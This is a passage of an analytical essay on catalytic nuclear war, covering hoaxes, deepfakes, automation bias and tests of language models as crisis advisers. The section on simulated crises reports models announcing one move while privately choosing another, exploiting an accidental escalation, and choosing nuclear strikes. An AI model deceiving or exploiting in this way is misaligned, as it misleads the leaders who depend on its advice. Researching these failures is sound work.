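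The case against Sheikh is plausible but unproven. A senior prison official confirmed that searchers had found phones and SIM cards on Sheikh, and Bisaria, a former Indian envoy to Pakistan, accepts that he was the caller. But Pakistan's military spokesman said he couldn't believe that such a call had reached the army chief. The Hindu placed Sheikh in a Karachi prison at the time, while Dawn placed him in Hyderabad, about 150 kilometres away.

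Some Pakistani diplomats and intelligence officials thought that someone in the Indian foreign ministry had made the call. Mukherjee said that people in Pakistan were using the story to divert attention from the attack (Embassy of India, *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee*, 2008). An Indian newspaper suggested that Pakistan's intelligence service was behind the call but, as Dawn noted, cited no source.

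It's also unclear how much of the alarm came from the hoax. Mukherjee really did speak to Qureshi by telephone the same evening, and in her memoir, as reported in NDTV's *Post-26/11, Condoleezza panicked when she couldn't reach Pranab* (2011), Rice traced the scare to that conversation. She recalled Mukherjee admitting he had told Qureshi that Pakistan was leaving India no choice but war. Indian officials told the American embassy that Mukherjee had made no threats, and Qureshi publicly agreed. If Rice's memory is accurate, people may have believed the hoax partly because it repeated something Mukherjee had just said.

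Even an Indian foreign ministry official briefly got the facts wrong. On 1 December she told American diplomats that Mukherjee had in fact called Zardari, according to a US embassy cable published as Scoop's *Mumbai Terror Attacks* (2008). India's national security adviser denied it later that day, and the official corrected herself on 3 December. The ambassador suspected that the official had been misled by notes that Mukherjee's office had prepared in case Zardari called. If Washington had asked her first on the night of the alert, she might have confirmed a threat that nobody in her government had made.

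The caller, whoever he was, may have had a much smaller aim than nuclear war. A mobilization against India would have pulled Pakistani troops away from the militants on the Afghan border, as one did in 2002. Captain Bill McQuilkin, who ran a Pentagon crisis team during the Mumbai attacks, worried that terrorists wanted Pakistan to move its nuclear weapons out of storage so that they could seize them.

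### The false Israeli threat of 2016

In December 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. Scroll.in's *Fake news story about Israel threatening Pakistan with nuclear attack irks Islamabad* dates the story to 20 December. The story attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who had left the post seven months earlier.

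Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, nevertheless responded three days later, writing on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too" (Dawn, *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position*, 2016). Israel's defence ministry replied on Twitter the next day that Ya'alon had never said it (the text is in TRT World's *Pakistani defence minister falls victim to fake news*). Asif later deleted his message, according to *Fake News, Real Consequences* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit.

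This is weaker evidence than the 2008 call because the two countries were not in a crisis, no forces are known to have moved, and a minister risks very little by tweeting. There is also no public evidence that the website wanted a war. But Asif was the defence minister of a nuclear state, and he repeated a fake nuclear threat. One call to a diplomat, or a search for the name of Israel's defence minister, would have shown that it was fake.

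### False reports in the fighting of May 2025

India launched missile strikes on 7 May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Pakistan retaliated, and the two countries fought until a ceasefire on 10 May. False reports about the fighting spread on both sides.

Khan, Raj and Khan (2025) collected 1,200 posts for *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, a report for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a Washington think tank. Of the 437 posts they examined on X, 179 came from verified accounts and only 73 carried a Community Note, a correction that users can attach to a misleading post. They searched for stories that fact-checkers had already flagged, so their sample can't show how common false posts were overall.

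Most of the false material was fairly crude. The most common technique was to relabel old footage, such as film of Israeli strikes on Gaza or a plane crash in Philadelphia. Other posts used video game clips, and an official Pakistani government account posted one in a montage that got 2.4 million views, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025). AI-generated images also spread widely. Khan and colleagues found that one, which purported to show a cricket stadium in Rawalpindi in ruins, had 9.6 million views.

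The fabricated video that came closest to affecting news coverage of the war showed the Pakistani military's spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting that India had shot down two Pakistani jets. Somebody had made it by altering footage from 2024. Several Indian outlets reported the admission as fact and then changed or removed their stories, according to Alt News' *News outlets first publish, then delete reports based on fake video*. Fake videos kept appearing after the ceasefire. In August 2025, Pakistani users shared one in which India's army chief appeared to admit losing six jets and 250 soldiers. Dawn identified it as a deepfake, a recording fabricated or altered with AI.

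A false report about Karachi's port shows how one claim can seem to have several independent sources. On 8 May an Indian nationalist account announced that the whole port was in ashes. At least ten Indian news channels then reported an attack based on such posts, and a cabinet minister, Kiren Rijiju, shared a story illustrated with a picture of a 2023 naval exercise. The next day the port's own account announced heavy damage from an Indian strike, a message the port said hackers had written. The channels had added no evidence to the posts they repeated, but the message from the port's account seemed to confirm the attack independently.

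Two other stories were more closely related to nuclear weapons. Indian channels falsely reported that a coup had removed Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, who has a large say over the country's nuclear arsenal. After the ceasefire, a group of Indian accounts posted nearly identical claims around midnight about a radiation leak in Pakistan, and one added a forged government letter. An Indian commander who believed the coup story might have wondered who controlled Pakistan's weapons, though nothing suggests that any commander did.

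None of this was an attempt at catalytic war. The people who spread the stories were mostly supporting their own country, and some said so. One Indian account told its followers to spread any news that damaged Pakistan, true or not.

The evidence that false stories affected the governments' decisions is also weak. Khan and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that these stories led both governments to take more belligerent positions, but they studied posts and broadcasts rather than decisions, and public anger over the killings and the strikes would have encouraged the same shift. Both governments could also check the most dramatic claims, since Pakistan knew whether Karachi's port was burning and India knew whether its own bases had been hit. A third party's false story would be more likely to work if the victim couldn't easily check it, as with a claim about a rival's secret intentions.

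### Johnson's three conditions

Johnson's 2021 reworking of catalytic war tries to explain why deceptions like these might become more dangerous. In his Modern War Institute summary, he names three conditions that make nuclear crises harder to manage than before, and he expects each to make the others worse.

Johnson uses the term "information complexity" for the amount of data that modern sensors and networks produce. He argues that it can overwhelm the people who have to judge whether a report is genuine, and that overwhelmed leaders may take greater risks. He notes that both the US Air Force and the US Navy have complained about too much data. Those complaints are evidence of overload but not of greater risk-taking, since an overwhelmed official might equally well decide to wait.

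The events of 2008 only partly fit the argument. Nayak and Krepon describe a flood of rumours from Mumbai on social media, but also a severe lack of good information. American intelligence on the attacks was so poor for the first two days that government task forces were watching CNN. The call to Zardari worked partly because nobody in Islamabad knew what India was planning.

Johnson also expects greater automation of nuclear command systems to encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. People who rely on software to sort intelligence may not notice that it has accepted a forgery. Psychologists have documented this bias in pilots and other operators, but no one knows how strongly it would affect officers handling a nuclear warning. During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the officers distrusted their displays within minutes.

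Johnson's remaining condition is disinformation, which AI makes easier to produce and more convincing. Apart from the false Israeli threat, his examples include a 2014 hoax about a chemical explosion in Louisiana, sent as text message alerts, and a fabricated video, shared on Russian social media in 2017, of an American B-52 dropping a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania. Neither the hoax nor the video led to a military response. Johnson also cites research finding that whether the public accepts a fake depends more on existing beliefs than on gullibility. That would help a third party during a crisis, when leaders already expect the worst.

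### Three imagined attacks

Johnson illustrates the argument with three fictional scenarios, including two described earlier, the false-flag cyber operation against two rivals and the false images of moving missile launchers. The images spread through social media and open-source mapping sites, and the deceived state, under pressure from its generals, strikes first.

In the scenario that depends most on fabricated media, a state hires hackers to make a deepfake video of State B's senior commanders planning a surprise attack on State C. The hackers leak it into the AI-assisted systems that C uses to collect intelligence. C attacks, and B quickly escalates because it fears losing its leaders.

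One weakness in the story is that C would have to consider how it came to have such a video. Suppose, with invented numbers, that real footage leaks from one secret plot in 1,000, and that somebody forges such footage in one out of 10,000 crises where there is no plot. The video would then be ten times as likely to appear if the plot were real than if it were not, and should raise C's suspicion from 1 percent to about 9 percent. If forgeries appeared in one out of 1,000 such crises, C would learn nothing from the video, and its suspicion should stay at 1 percent. Because real footage of this kind is so rare, even a few forgeries make such a video nearly worthless as evidence.

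That calculation assumes that analysts know where the video came from. If software summarized it as "reporting on enemy planning" alongside genuine intercepts, a minister might never learn that the claim came from one leaked file. This is the strongest part of Johnson's argument, but it depends on how intelligence agencies use such software, and they don't publish that.

A double-sided attack, designed to make each state blame the other, has an advantage for the third party because deceiving just one government could be enough to start a war. If each government had an independent 30 percent chance of believing the deception, the chance that at least one would believe it is 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent. The danger is greatest if neither side asks the other what happened, because each would then see the other's precautions as confirmation of its suspicions.

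The disadvantage of deceiving both sides is that they can compare the messages they received. If India and Pakistan had each reported a threatening call that the other denied making, a third party would have been an obvious explanation. The 2008 case, as investigators described it, is the closest to a real attempt to deceive both sides, and the Indian side wasn't fooled.

Johnson's scenarios are imagined, and he acknowledged in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2023) that his arguments there were mostly deductive because there is so little evidence about nuclear escalation. His book *AI and the Bomb* opens with an invented war between China and the United States that takes less than two hours in June 2025. Arms Control Today's review, *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), called the book the most important recent one on preventing nuclear war and praised the way it extends catalytic war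 to states and groups without nuclear weapons. The review supports the value of the question but offers no new evidence that such an attack would work.

Real cases show that a deceiver can reach a head of state and be believed, and that a military alert can follow. There is no evidence that leaders would go on to launch a nuclear strike because of a fake call or video. Leaders also usually have time to ask questions, because a forged threat doesn't impose the half-hour deadline that a false missile warning does.

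### Whether ordinary checks would catch a forgery

Governments normally learn about each other's intentions through official channels, not social media. Leaders' offices arrange most calls in advance, often with interpreters and note-takers on the line. Ambassadors can ask for an explanation, and several rivals have hotlines.

Intelligence agencies can look for signs of a real threat, such as troops leaving their barracks or aircraft moving to forward bases. Officials also know that rivals and pranksters lie online, and most of them ignored the false stories of 2025.

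These checks have a good record when people use them. In 2008 the State Department's operations centre screened out a call that was probably from the same impostor, and the White House switchboard refused to connect a suspicious caller to President Bush. India's foreign ministry also stopped him. But the checks failed in Pakistan, either because staff skipped them under stress, as Dawn reported, or because staff followed them and a false call still passed, as the information minister's statement implies.

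Poland had a similar failure on the night the missile hit Przewodów in November 2022. President Andrzej Duda spent several minutes on the phone discussing the explosion with a Russian prankster posing as the French president, Emmanuel Macron. In the recording, Duda said he was being extra careful and didn't want a war with Russia. His office later said he had become suspicious and ended the call. The hoax did no known harm, but an impostor had reached a NATO president while the alliance was still working out who had fired the missile.

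Pakistan tightened its rules after the 2008 call. In NTI's *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence*, Johnson recommends measures including authentication codes and safeguards against cyberattacks. He also suggested in 2021 that governments might use social media as an independent check on their own threat assessments. The 2025 fighting is a reason to be wary of that idea, since ISD found that the Pakistani government's video-game clip went more than 20 hours without a Community Note and that X's chatbot, Grok, sometimes took days to verify a claim.

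### Whether people can recognize a fabricated voice or video

The man who called Zardari apparently used his own voice. Indian officials said that Mukherjee and Zardari had never spoken by telephone, so Zardari had little reason to know how the minister sounded and was easy to fool. Voice cloning would matter more when the caller impersonates someone the listener knows well.

Impostors have begun to use AI imitations of voices to try to deceive officials. In mid-2025 someone posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, contacted three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable that reached the press. The impostor used the messaging app Signal and left at least two of them voice messages that imitated Rubio with AI. An American official said the attempts had failed and weren't very sophisticated.

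Experiments suggest that listeners can't reliably detect cloned voices. In a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports*, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid played people real voices and AI clones of them. Listeners judged a clone to be the same person as the original about 80 percent of the time. They recognized a cloned voice as artificial only about 60 percent of the time, when guessing would have been right half the time. In a 2024 review of 56 papers on fabricated text, images, audio and video, Alexander Diel and colleagues found that people's overall accuracy in detecting fabrications was about 56 percent.

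Video may be no more persuasive than simpler forgeries. In a 2025 study in the *Journal of Politics*, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested fabricated political scandals on 5,750 Americans. Nearly half of the people who saw a deepfake video believed it, but written headlines and audio recordings were about as convincing. By that measure, a third party with a plausible false story would gain little from adding a video.

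All three studies tested members of the public, who had no staff, intelligence reports or telephone number for the person in the recording. Officials have these resources and might do better, or they might do worse if they were exhausted and already expected an attack. The experiments tested whether people can detect a fake by listening or watching, and a president's staff should assume he can't.

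Barari and his co-authors also found that party loyalty mostly affected whether people recognized real videos as real. The same bias could make people doubt a genuine reassurance. If Mukherjee had denied the threat on video in 2008, Zardari's advisers would probably have believed that it was him, but a minister who did so today might first have to prove that the video was real.

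## Why a government might strike on false evidence

A government that believes a forged warning still has to decide whether to strike. Thomas Schelling, an economist at Harvard, made this the central point of *Meteors, Mischief, and War* in 1960: "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." Because an accident or a third party's mischief can only prompt a decision, he wanted governments to constrain the decision as well as prevent the accident.

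One of Schelling's examples was Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*. Albania bombs Naples, somebody unknown bombs Tel Aviv, and Egypt bombs Washington. The Americans then retaliate against Russia, because someone has only minutes to decide and apparently decides wrongly. Schelling suspected that the story reached war too easily, since two large countries in it were planning a war anyway. He wanted to know why some alarms would lead to war and others wouldn't.

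### Reciprocal fear

He argued that a false alarm could hardly start a full-scale war unless striking first seemed to bring a large advantage, because otherwise a government could wait for better evidence.

In normal times, a government compares attacking with staying at peace, and war looks worse. During an alarm, when it thinks its rival is about to attack, it compares striking first with being struck first. If being struck first looks much worse, attacking can seem like the cautious choice.

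In *The Strategy of Conflict*, published the same year, Schelling described how two such fears can feed each other. He called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. The burglar may only want to leave, and the householder may be happy to let him. But each might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

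This fear could help a third party. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a forged warning persuades government A that there is a 50 percent chance B is attacking. A also thinks that if B isn't attacking, there is a 30 percent chance B will notice A's preparations, panic and strike first. A would then put the chance of an attack at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 65 percent, with the extra 15 points coming from its fear that B will panic.

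A secure second-strike force lets A wait, and Schelling pointed out that it also calms B. Because B knows that A can wait, it has less reason to expect a panicky strike and can wait too. In the example, the 30 percent would shrink even with the same forgery.

A government may want missiles that can destroy its rival's missiles because they make it look stronger, but they also make the rival easier to provoke with a false warning. Schelling pointed out that the fear of being struck first gives the rival a reason to strike quickly rather than deterring it from striking.

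Survivable forces are also harder to build than they sound. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) disputed that a few hydrogen bombs would deter any enemy. A journalist had supposed that ten old bombers could deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter estimated that even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack directed at it.

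Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliating force had to clear. It had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, get an order from its leaders, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences and destroy its targets. Getting the order is a problem even for a country with submarines at sea. If its leaders expect to die or lose contact with the submarines in the first minutes of a war, they may feel they have to give the order before that happens.

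### How sure a leader would have to be

Schelling said that a government deciding whether to strike would weigh the harm from a war it started, the greater harm from a war it failed to start in time, and the probability that war was coming anyway. A short calculation turns this into a threshold. It needs three losses, all measured against a day on which nothing happens:

| | The attack is real | The attack is false |
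|---|---|---|
| Strike now | a | c |
| Wait | b | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the attack is real. The expected loss from striking is p × a + (1 − p) × c, and the expected loss from waiting is p × b. Striking looks better if

p × b > p × a + (1 − p) × c

which rearranges to

p > c / (c + b − a)

The difference b − a is what a country gains by striking first in a war that is really coming. If b equals a, the threshold is 100 percent, and no warning short of certainty makes striking look better.

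For a country with vulnerable forces, invented losses of a = 60, b = 100 and c = 60 give a threshold of 60 / (60 + 100 − 60), or 60 percent. A country with survivable forces suffers terribly whatever it does, because its rival will retaliate too, but it gains very little by going first. If its losses are a = 95, b = 100 and c = 95, its threshold is 95 percent.

In both examples a equals c, on the assumption that the rival's retaliation would be about as bad whether or not it had been attacking, so the threshold is a/b. The assumption could fail if the rival had a small arsenal that a surprise strike might almost wipe out, especially if the rival wasn't expecting war. With a = 20, b = 100 and c = 10, the threshold falls to 10 / 90, or 11 percent. A leader who believed those numbers might attack on a warning that he thought was probably false.

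The threshold also determines how convincing a forgery has to be. If a government in a crisis initially puts the chance of an attack at 1 percent, the forged evidence must seem about 150 times more likely to appear during a real attack than otherwise to raise that estimate past 60 percent. Raising it past 95 percent takes a ratio of about 1,900. On an ordinary day, when the government might start at one in a million, the ratios are about 1.5 million and 19 million. The single false sensor report in the earlier crisis example raised the estimate to 91 percent, so it would make striking look better to the vulnerable country but not to the survivable one.

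### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation's biggest omission is that leaders can do more than strike or wait. They can send bombers into the air, move to a bunker, telephone the rival or ask for another sensor reading. Most of these steps have little downside and improve the evidence. The calculation also treats waiting as a single choice, when a government could wait five minutes and then decide again.

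The calculation also takes p as given, but nobody can measure it. Officers may report their confidence as "high" or "medium", and a president has to judge from that whether to launch. The third party is trying to distort the president's estimate of p.

The values of a, b and c also reflect a leader's judgment and can't be measured exactly. He may care about his own survival, his place in history or an ally that would be destroyed first. He may think that killing millions of people by mistake is worse than anything that could happen to his own country. In that case c is larger than b, and with a = 95, b = 100 and c = 200, the threshold is about 98 percent.

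Finally, people under such stress may not calculate at all. Schelling thought a decision-maker might be too indecisive, or too wise, to act as fast as a computer. Others might be too frightened or too angry to wait. The threshold is useful mainly for showing the direction of each influence. Fear of losing the force lowers it, and a secure force raises it.

### What going on alert does

Governments usually react to a warning by putting their forces on higher alert, well before they consider launching. Whether this makes a mistaken war more likely depends on the kind of alert.

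Schelling argued that a force prone to accidents isn't necessarily prone to accidental war. His example was armed bombers, which might well have more accidents if kept in the air than on the ground. But a bomber in the air can't be destroyed on its runway, so a government with some of its force airborne has less need to react quickly to an ambiguous report.

A country whose nuclear weapons might not survive an attack can instead plan to launch on warning. Schelling thought warning systems and survivable weapons were partly substitutes and competed for the same money. Each time an alarm goes off, a country that relies on warning must either launch and risk starting a war by mistake, or wait and risk losing its weapons.

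According to *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), American warning teams must say by the fourth minute after a launch how confident they are that missiles threaten North America. Radars could confirm an attack by intercontinental missiles only about six minutes later. The gap would be longer for a fractional orbital weapon, which enters a low orbit and comes down before completing a circuit, because the radars would detect it only at about 15 minutes.

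An alert that hides or disperses weapons reduces what a government would lose by waiting, so it raises the threshold for striking. An alert that only shortens the time needed to fire doesn't protect weapons that couldn't survive an attack. A rival may not be able to tell the two apart. It sees submarines leaving port and crews going to their posts, which would also happen before a real attack.

One well-documented alert did not lead to escalation. On the night of 24 October 1973, after the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev suggested he might send troops to Egypt, the United States raised the alert level of its forces around the world. Viktor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who took notes at Politburo meetings, later wrote that the members were baffled and decided not to respond with an alert of their own. Both countries had secure second-strike forces, and neither had much reason to think the other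 wanted a nuclear war over Egypt. A government with a small arsenal on bases that its enemy could reach in ten minutes might have reacted differently.

Standing down from a high alert is also dangerous. Schelling worried that if both sides had gone on extraordinary alert, whichever relaxed first would be exposed to attack. While both stayed on alert, accidents and false alarms would be more likely, and each side would be more inclined to interpret them as hostile. He suggested ways for the two sides to reassure each other and stand down together.

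Similar reasoning complicates proposals to keep nuclear missiles off alert permanently, for example by storing the warheads separately. Like China's older practice, this would rule out a launch on forged sensor data alone. Critics reply that in a crisis both sides might rush to put the warheads back, and the side that finished first would have a brief advantage. The objection is weaker if some of the weapons are on submarines, because finishing first would then gain little. Schelling made a related point about disarmament, that having fewer weapons could mean fewer accidents, but a force so small that it might not survive an attack would make both its owner and its rival jumpy.

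### AI between the warning and the leader

Forged evidence increasingly has to pass through software before it reaches a leader. Software that combines sensor data or summarizes intelligence can change how likely an attack seems and how much time leaders think they have to respond, even though it doesn't decide whether to strike.

Seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI. Those pledges still allow extensive use of AI in the analysis that reaches leaders.

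The United States has been the most open about what it wants from AI. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said that AI could get information to commanders faster but must never make decisions for them. NORAD has tested a program called Pathfinder, which uses machine learning to combine radar data on aircraft approaching North America, including data that older systems discarded. Neither the use Cotton described nor Pathfinder has AI declare a missile attack.

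*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that US Central Command made heavy use of the Maven Smart System, which finds and tracks targets, in the war against Iran. The system gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, has used systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza. Officers who get used to such tools in a conventional war may expect similar ones in a nuclear crisis.

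Russia inherited the best-known example of nuclear automation, a Soviet system called Perimeter. According to former Soviet officers, leaders could switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, it would give a small crew in a bunker the authority to launch. Such a system could make a catalytic war less likely, because leaders who know that retaliation is assured can wait before striking. But it also relies on sensors and software whose mistakes could be disastrous.

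Governments might also want automation to make their nuclear threats more credible. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a survey experiment, suggested that this may work because people have less chance to back down. A country that automates for this reason also has fewer chances to notice a forgery. China, India, Pakistan and North Korea have published very little about AI in their nuclear forces, so outsiders can't say how much any of them uses it.

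### Automation bias

Automation bias, which Johnson expects to get worse, can lead operators to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or to act on a machine's wrong advice. A third party that fed a forgery into a warning or intelligence system would be counting on the second error.

People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's correct output. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Officers with the same distrust might ignore software that had correctly identified a warning as a forgery.

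Kahn and colleagues tested both tendencies on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task. The cadets were less prone to both tendencies, and the researchers think their military education and experience with AI may explain this.

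The result is encouraging, but the study's conditions were far from those of a nuclear warning centre. The cadets volunteered for a few bonus marks, and no lives depended on their answers. They were also students in an introductory international relations course, while the generals who advise presidents are in their fifties and sixties and trained before such tools existed. The study can't show whether training caused the difference, because people who choose West Point may already differ from others.

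Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors with a machine that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The American crews of 1979 and 1980 dealt with a doubtful detection about twice a week, and they were quick to distrust their screens. If designers of warning systems used software to filter out nearly all of those detections, they would save crews a lot of work but leave them with little practice at doubting alarms, and a forgery that got through might be the first alarm some of them had ever seen.

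### Language models in simulated crises

A leader might also ask an AI system what to do. Researchers have begun to test what advice large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would give in a nuclear crisis.

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran 14-day simulations in which copies of the same language model governed eight invented countries. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons. These models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

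*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more elaborate test at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the crisis, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what they intended to do, and privately chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

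At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. The university's summary, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives this figure for nuclear threats, while the paper gives it for both threats and use. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which a rule simulating accidents escalated to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

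One of Payne's scenarios comes close to a double-sided catalytic attack. Before either player had acted, each read in its instructions that credible intelligence showed the other preparing a massive first strike, perhaps within hours. In the game between Gemini and GPT-5.2, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. Claude began its game against Gemini by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. It wrote that the intelligence was only moderately reliable and that acting on it might trigger the war it was trying to prevent. It later escalated and won.

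Different models responded very differently to the same false report. But the instructions also said that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. This set a low and b very high, so even a weak warning would be enough to meet the threshold. A real government with submarines at sea would be in a very different position, and it's not clear that an AI adviser would have to accept what these instructions claimed.

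Time pressure seemed to matter as well. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. Payne notes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from other differences between the scenarios. Still, a missile warning leaves only minutes to respond, so the result is a reason to test models under that kind of deadline before giving them a role in responding to warnings.

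The accident rule is also relevant to mistaken blame. An accident escalated a player's move by one to three steps, and only that player knew it was unintended. The opponent saw only the action and had to guess whether it was deliberate. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games, and some models tried to exploit the confusion instead of clearing it up. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and treated this as an opening.

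The rules of the game probably explain much of the aggression. The player that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the game didn't count deaths. A model playing to win had good reason to use nuclear weapons. A human player might have done the same, but Payne had no human players for comparison. He also warned that 21 games were too few to establish all of his findings, and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested.

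Jensen and colleagues got a very different result without using a game. They gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios written by international relations scholars and asked them to recommend one of five responses to each, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. They tried each scenario with different countries making the decision and asked every question five times. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. The models recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model.

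The models' answers were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent it switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options. The models recommended nuclear threats or use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea, compared with about 10 percent for the United States. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and mentioned the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate for three of the models, by up to 8 percentage points.

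The same forgery by a third party might therefore lead to calm advice on one occasion and a nuclear threat on another. However, the format didn't let the models ask for more information, which would be the most useful response to a forgery. Jensen and colleagues also had no answers from human experts, and they point out that even experts can disagree sharply.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested moral reluctance, which the threshold leaves out. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory and carried no penalty in the game, so a and c were zero and any reluctance to launch had to come from something else.

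Five of the nine models launched in most cases, whatever the language. When it was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. With the same English prompt, it launched 93 percent of the time when the researcher told it to reason in English and 37 percent when he told it to reason in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned the moral consequences of launching, though the prompt had not.

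The setting was very artificial, and several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Each result rests on only 30 runs. But if the language of the reasoning can change an answer this much, officials would have trouble predicting how an AI adviser would respond to a crisis its makers had not anticipated.

Only one study, *Age of LLM* (2026), comes close to testing how a model would react to a warning. In its strategy game, two models fight for control of a map and can build nuclear weapons. In all 46 matches that involved a nuclear launch, the winner fired once and the loser never did. The loser did not know that a bomb was coming, because the game's early-warning signal went off only under conditions that never arose. It is still unknown whether a warning would have made the loser fire back. None of these studies included a third party that might have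 forged the warning, and none let the models check whether it was true.

### Software that looks for forgeries

AI could also make leaders harder to fool. Software could compare a reported launch with data from every satellite and radar in seconds, and flag an attack that appeared in the processed data but not in the sensor readings, as the false attacks of 1979 and 1980 did. It could check whether a supposed missile was moving the way a real one would, or whether a leaked video matched satellite images of the bases it mentioned. If these checks took less time than a conference call, leaders would have more time to think. Horowitz and his co-authors, who are generally cautious about automation, accept that some forms of it could make nuclear operations more reliable.

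The main difficulty in training a program to tell a real nuclear missile attack from a forged one is a lack of examples. A program that detects credit card fraud can learn from millions of cases, but nobody has ever recorded either kind of missile attack. Developers would have to train the program on simulations, and a forger might think of something that the simulations left out. Detectors of fabricated media have already had this problem. In 2025, Nuria Chandra and colleagues found that open-source detectors did far worse on fakes that had circulated online the year before than on the older fakes in standard tests.

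A good forgery detector could make a mistaken strike more likely. In the earlier crisis, a real attack and a successful forgery each have a 1 percent chance, so two matching sensor reports leave the probability of a real attack at about 50 percent. Both countries in the threshold example would wait. If a detector flags 90 percent of forgeries and wrongly flags 5 percent of real attacks (these numbers are also invented), a flag lowers the probability of a real attack to about 5 percent, and waiting is an easy choice.

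If the detector doesn't flag the report, the odds that the attack is real are 0.95 to 0.10, a probability of about 90 percent. The country with vulnerable forces, whose threshold is 60 percent, would strike. It would always have waited without the detector, but now one forgery in ten would lead it to attack an innocent rival. The country with survivable forces would still wait, because its threshold is 95 percent.

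## How nuclear rivals check with each other

A government that suspects that a warning of attack is forged can ask its rival what is going on. But a rival that had really attacked would lie, so the answer helps only if other evidence supports it.

### Schelling's proposals

In 1960, Schelling wrote that after an accident, or "possible mischief by a third party", Washington and Moscow might not be able to find out quickly what had happened. They could still show each other that neither was treating it as an attack. One side could tell the other that it knew the event was an accident and ask it to take no action until the situation was clear.

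Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, argued that both countries had an interest in not letting a third party provoke them into war, intentionally or not, even if they didn't trust each other. He thought the two sides might struggle to reach a real understanding unless they openly admitted their distrust. He noted that ancient despots who hated each other had drunk wine from the same glass and had even deliberately exchanged spies, so that each court got information it could believe.

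Much of what he suggested was inexpensive. The two governments could agree beforehand on who would contact whom, what each could offer to calm the other, and what each would demand for its own reassurance. He also wanted some Russians stationed at important points around the United States, where they could look at whatever the Americans invited them to see and report home at once through their own channels. They would have to be in place before a crisis, because nobody could choose, brief and fly in observers once it had begun.

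The observers' reports would be stronger evidence than a rival's denial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after an unexplained explosion a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival did it. An innocent rival would always deny it, and a guilty one would deny it 95 percent of the time, so a denial lowers the estimate only to about 49 percent. Now suppose the government's own observers report that the rival's bombers are parked and its crews are on leave. If they would see this 90 percent of the time when the rival was innocent and 10 percent of the time when it was starting a war, the estimate falls to about 10 percent.

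Schelling acknowledged that observers might also help an enemy target the host's weapons or learn when they were out of action. Neither country adopted his scheme for standing observers, though later arms control treaties let inspectors visit missile bases.

### The hotline

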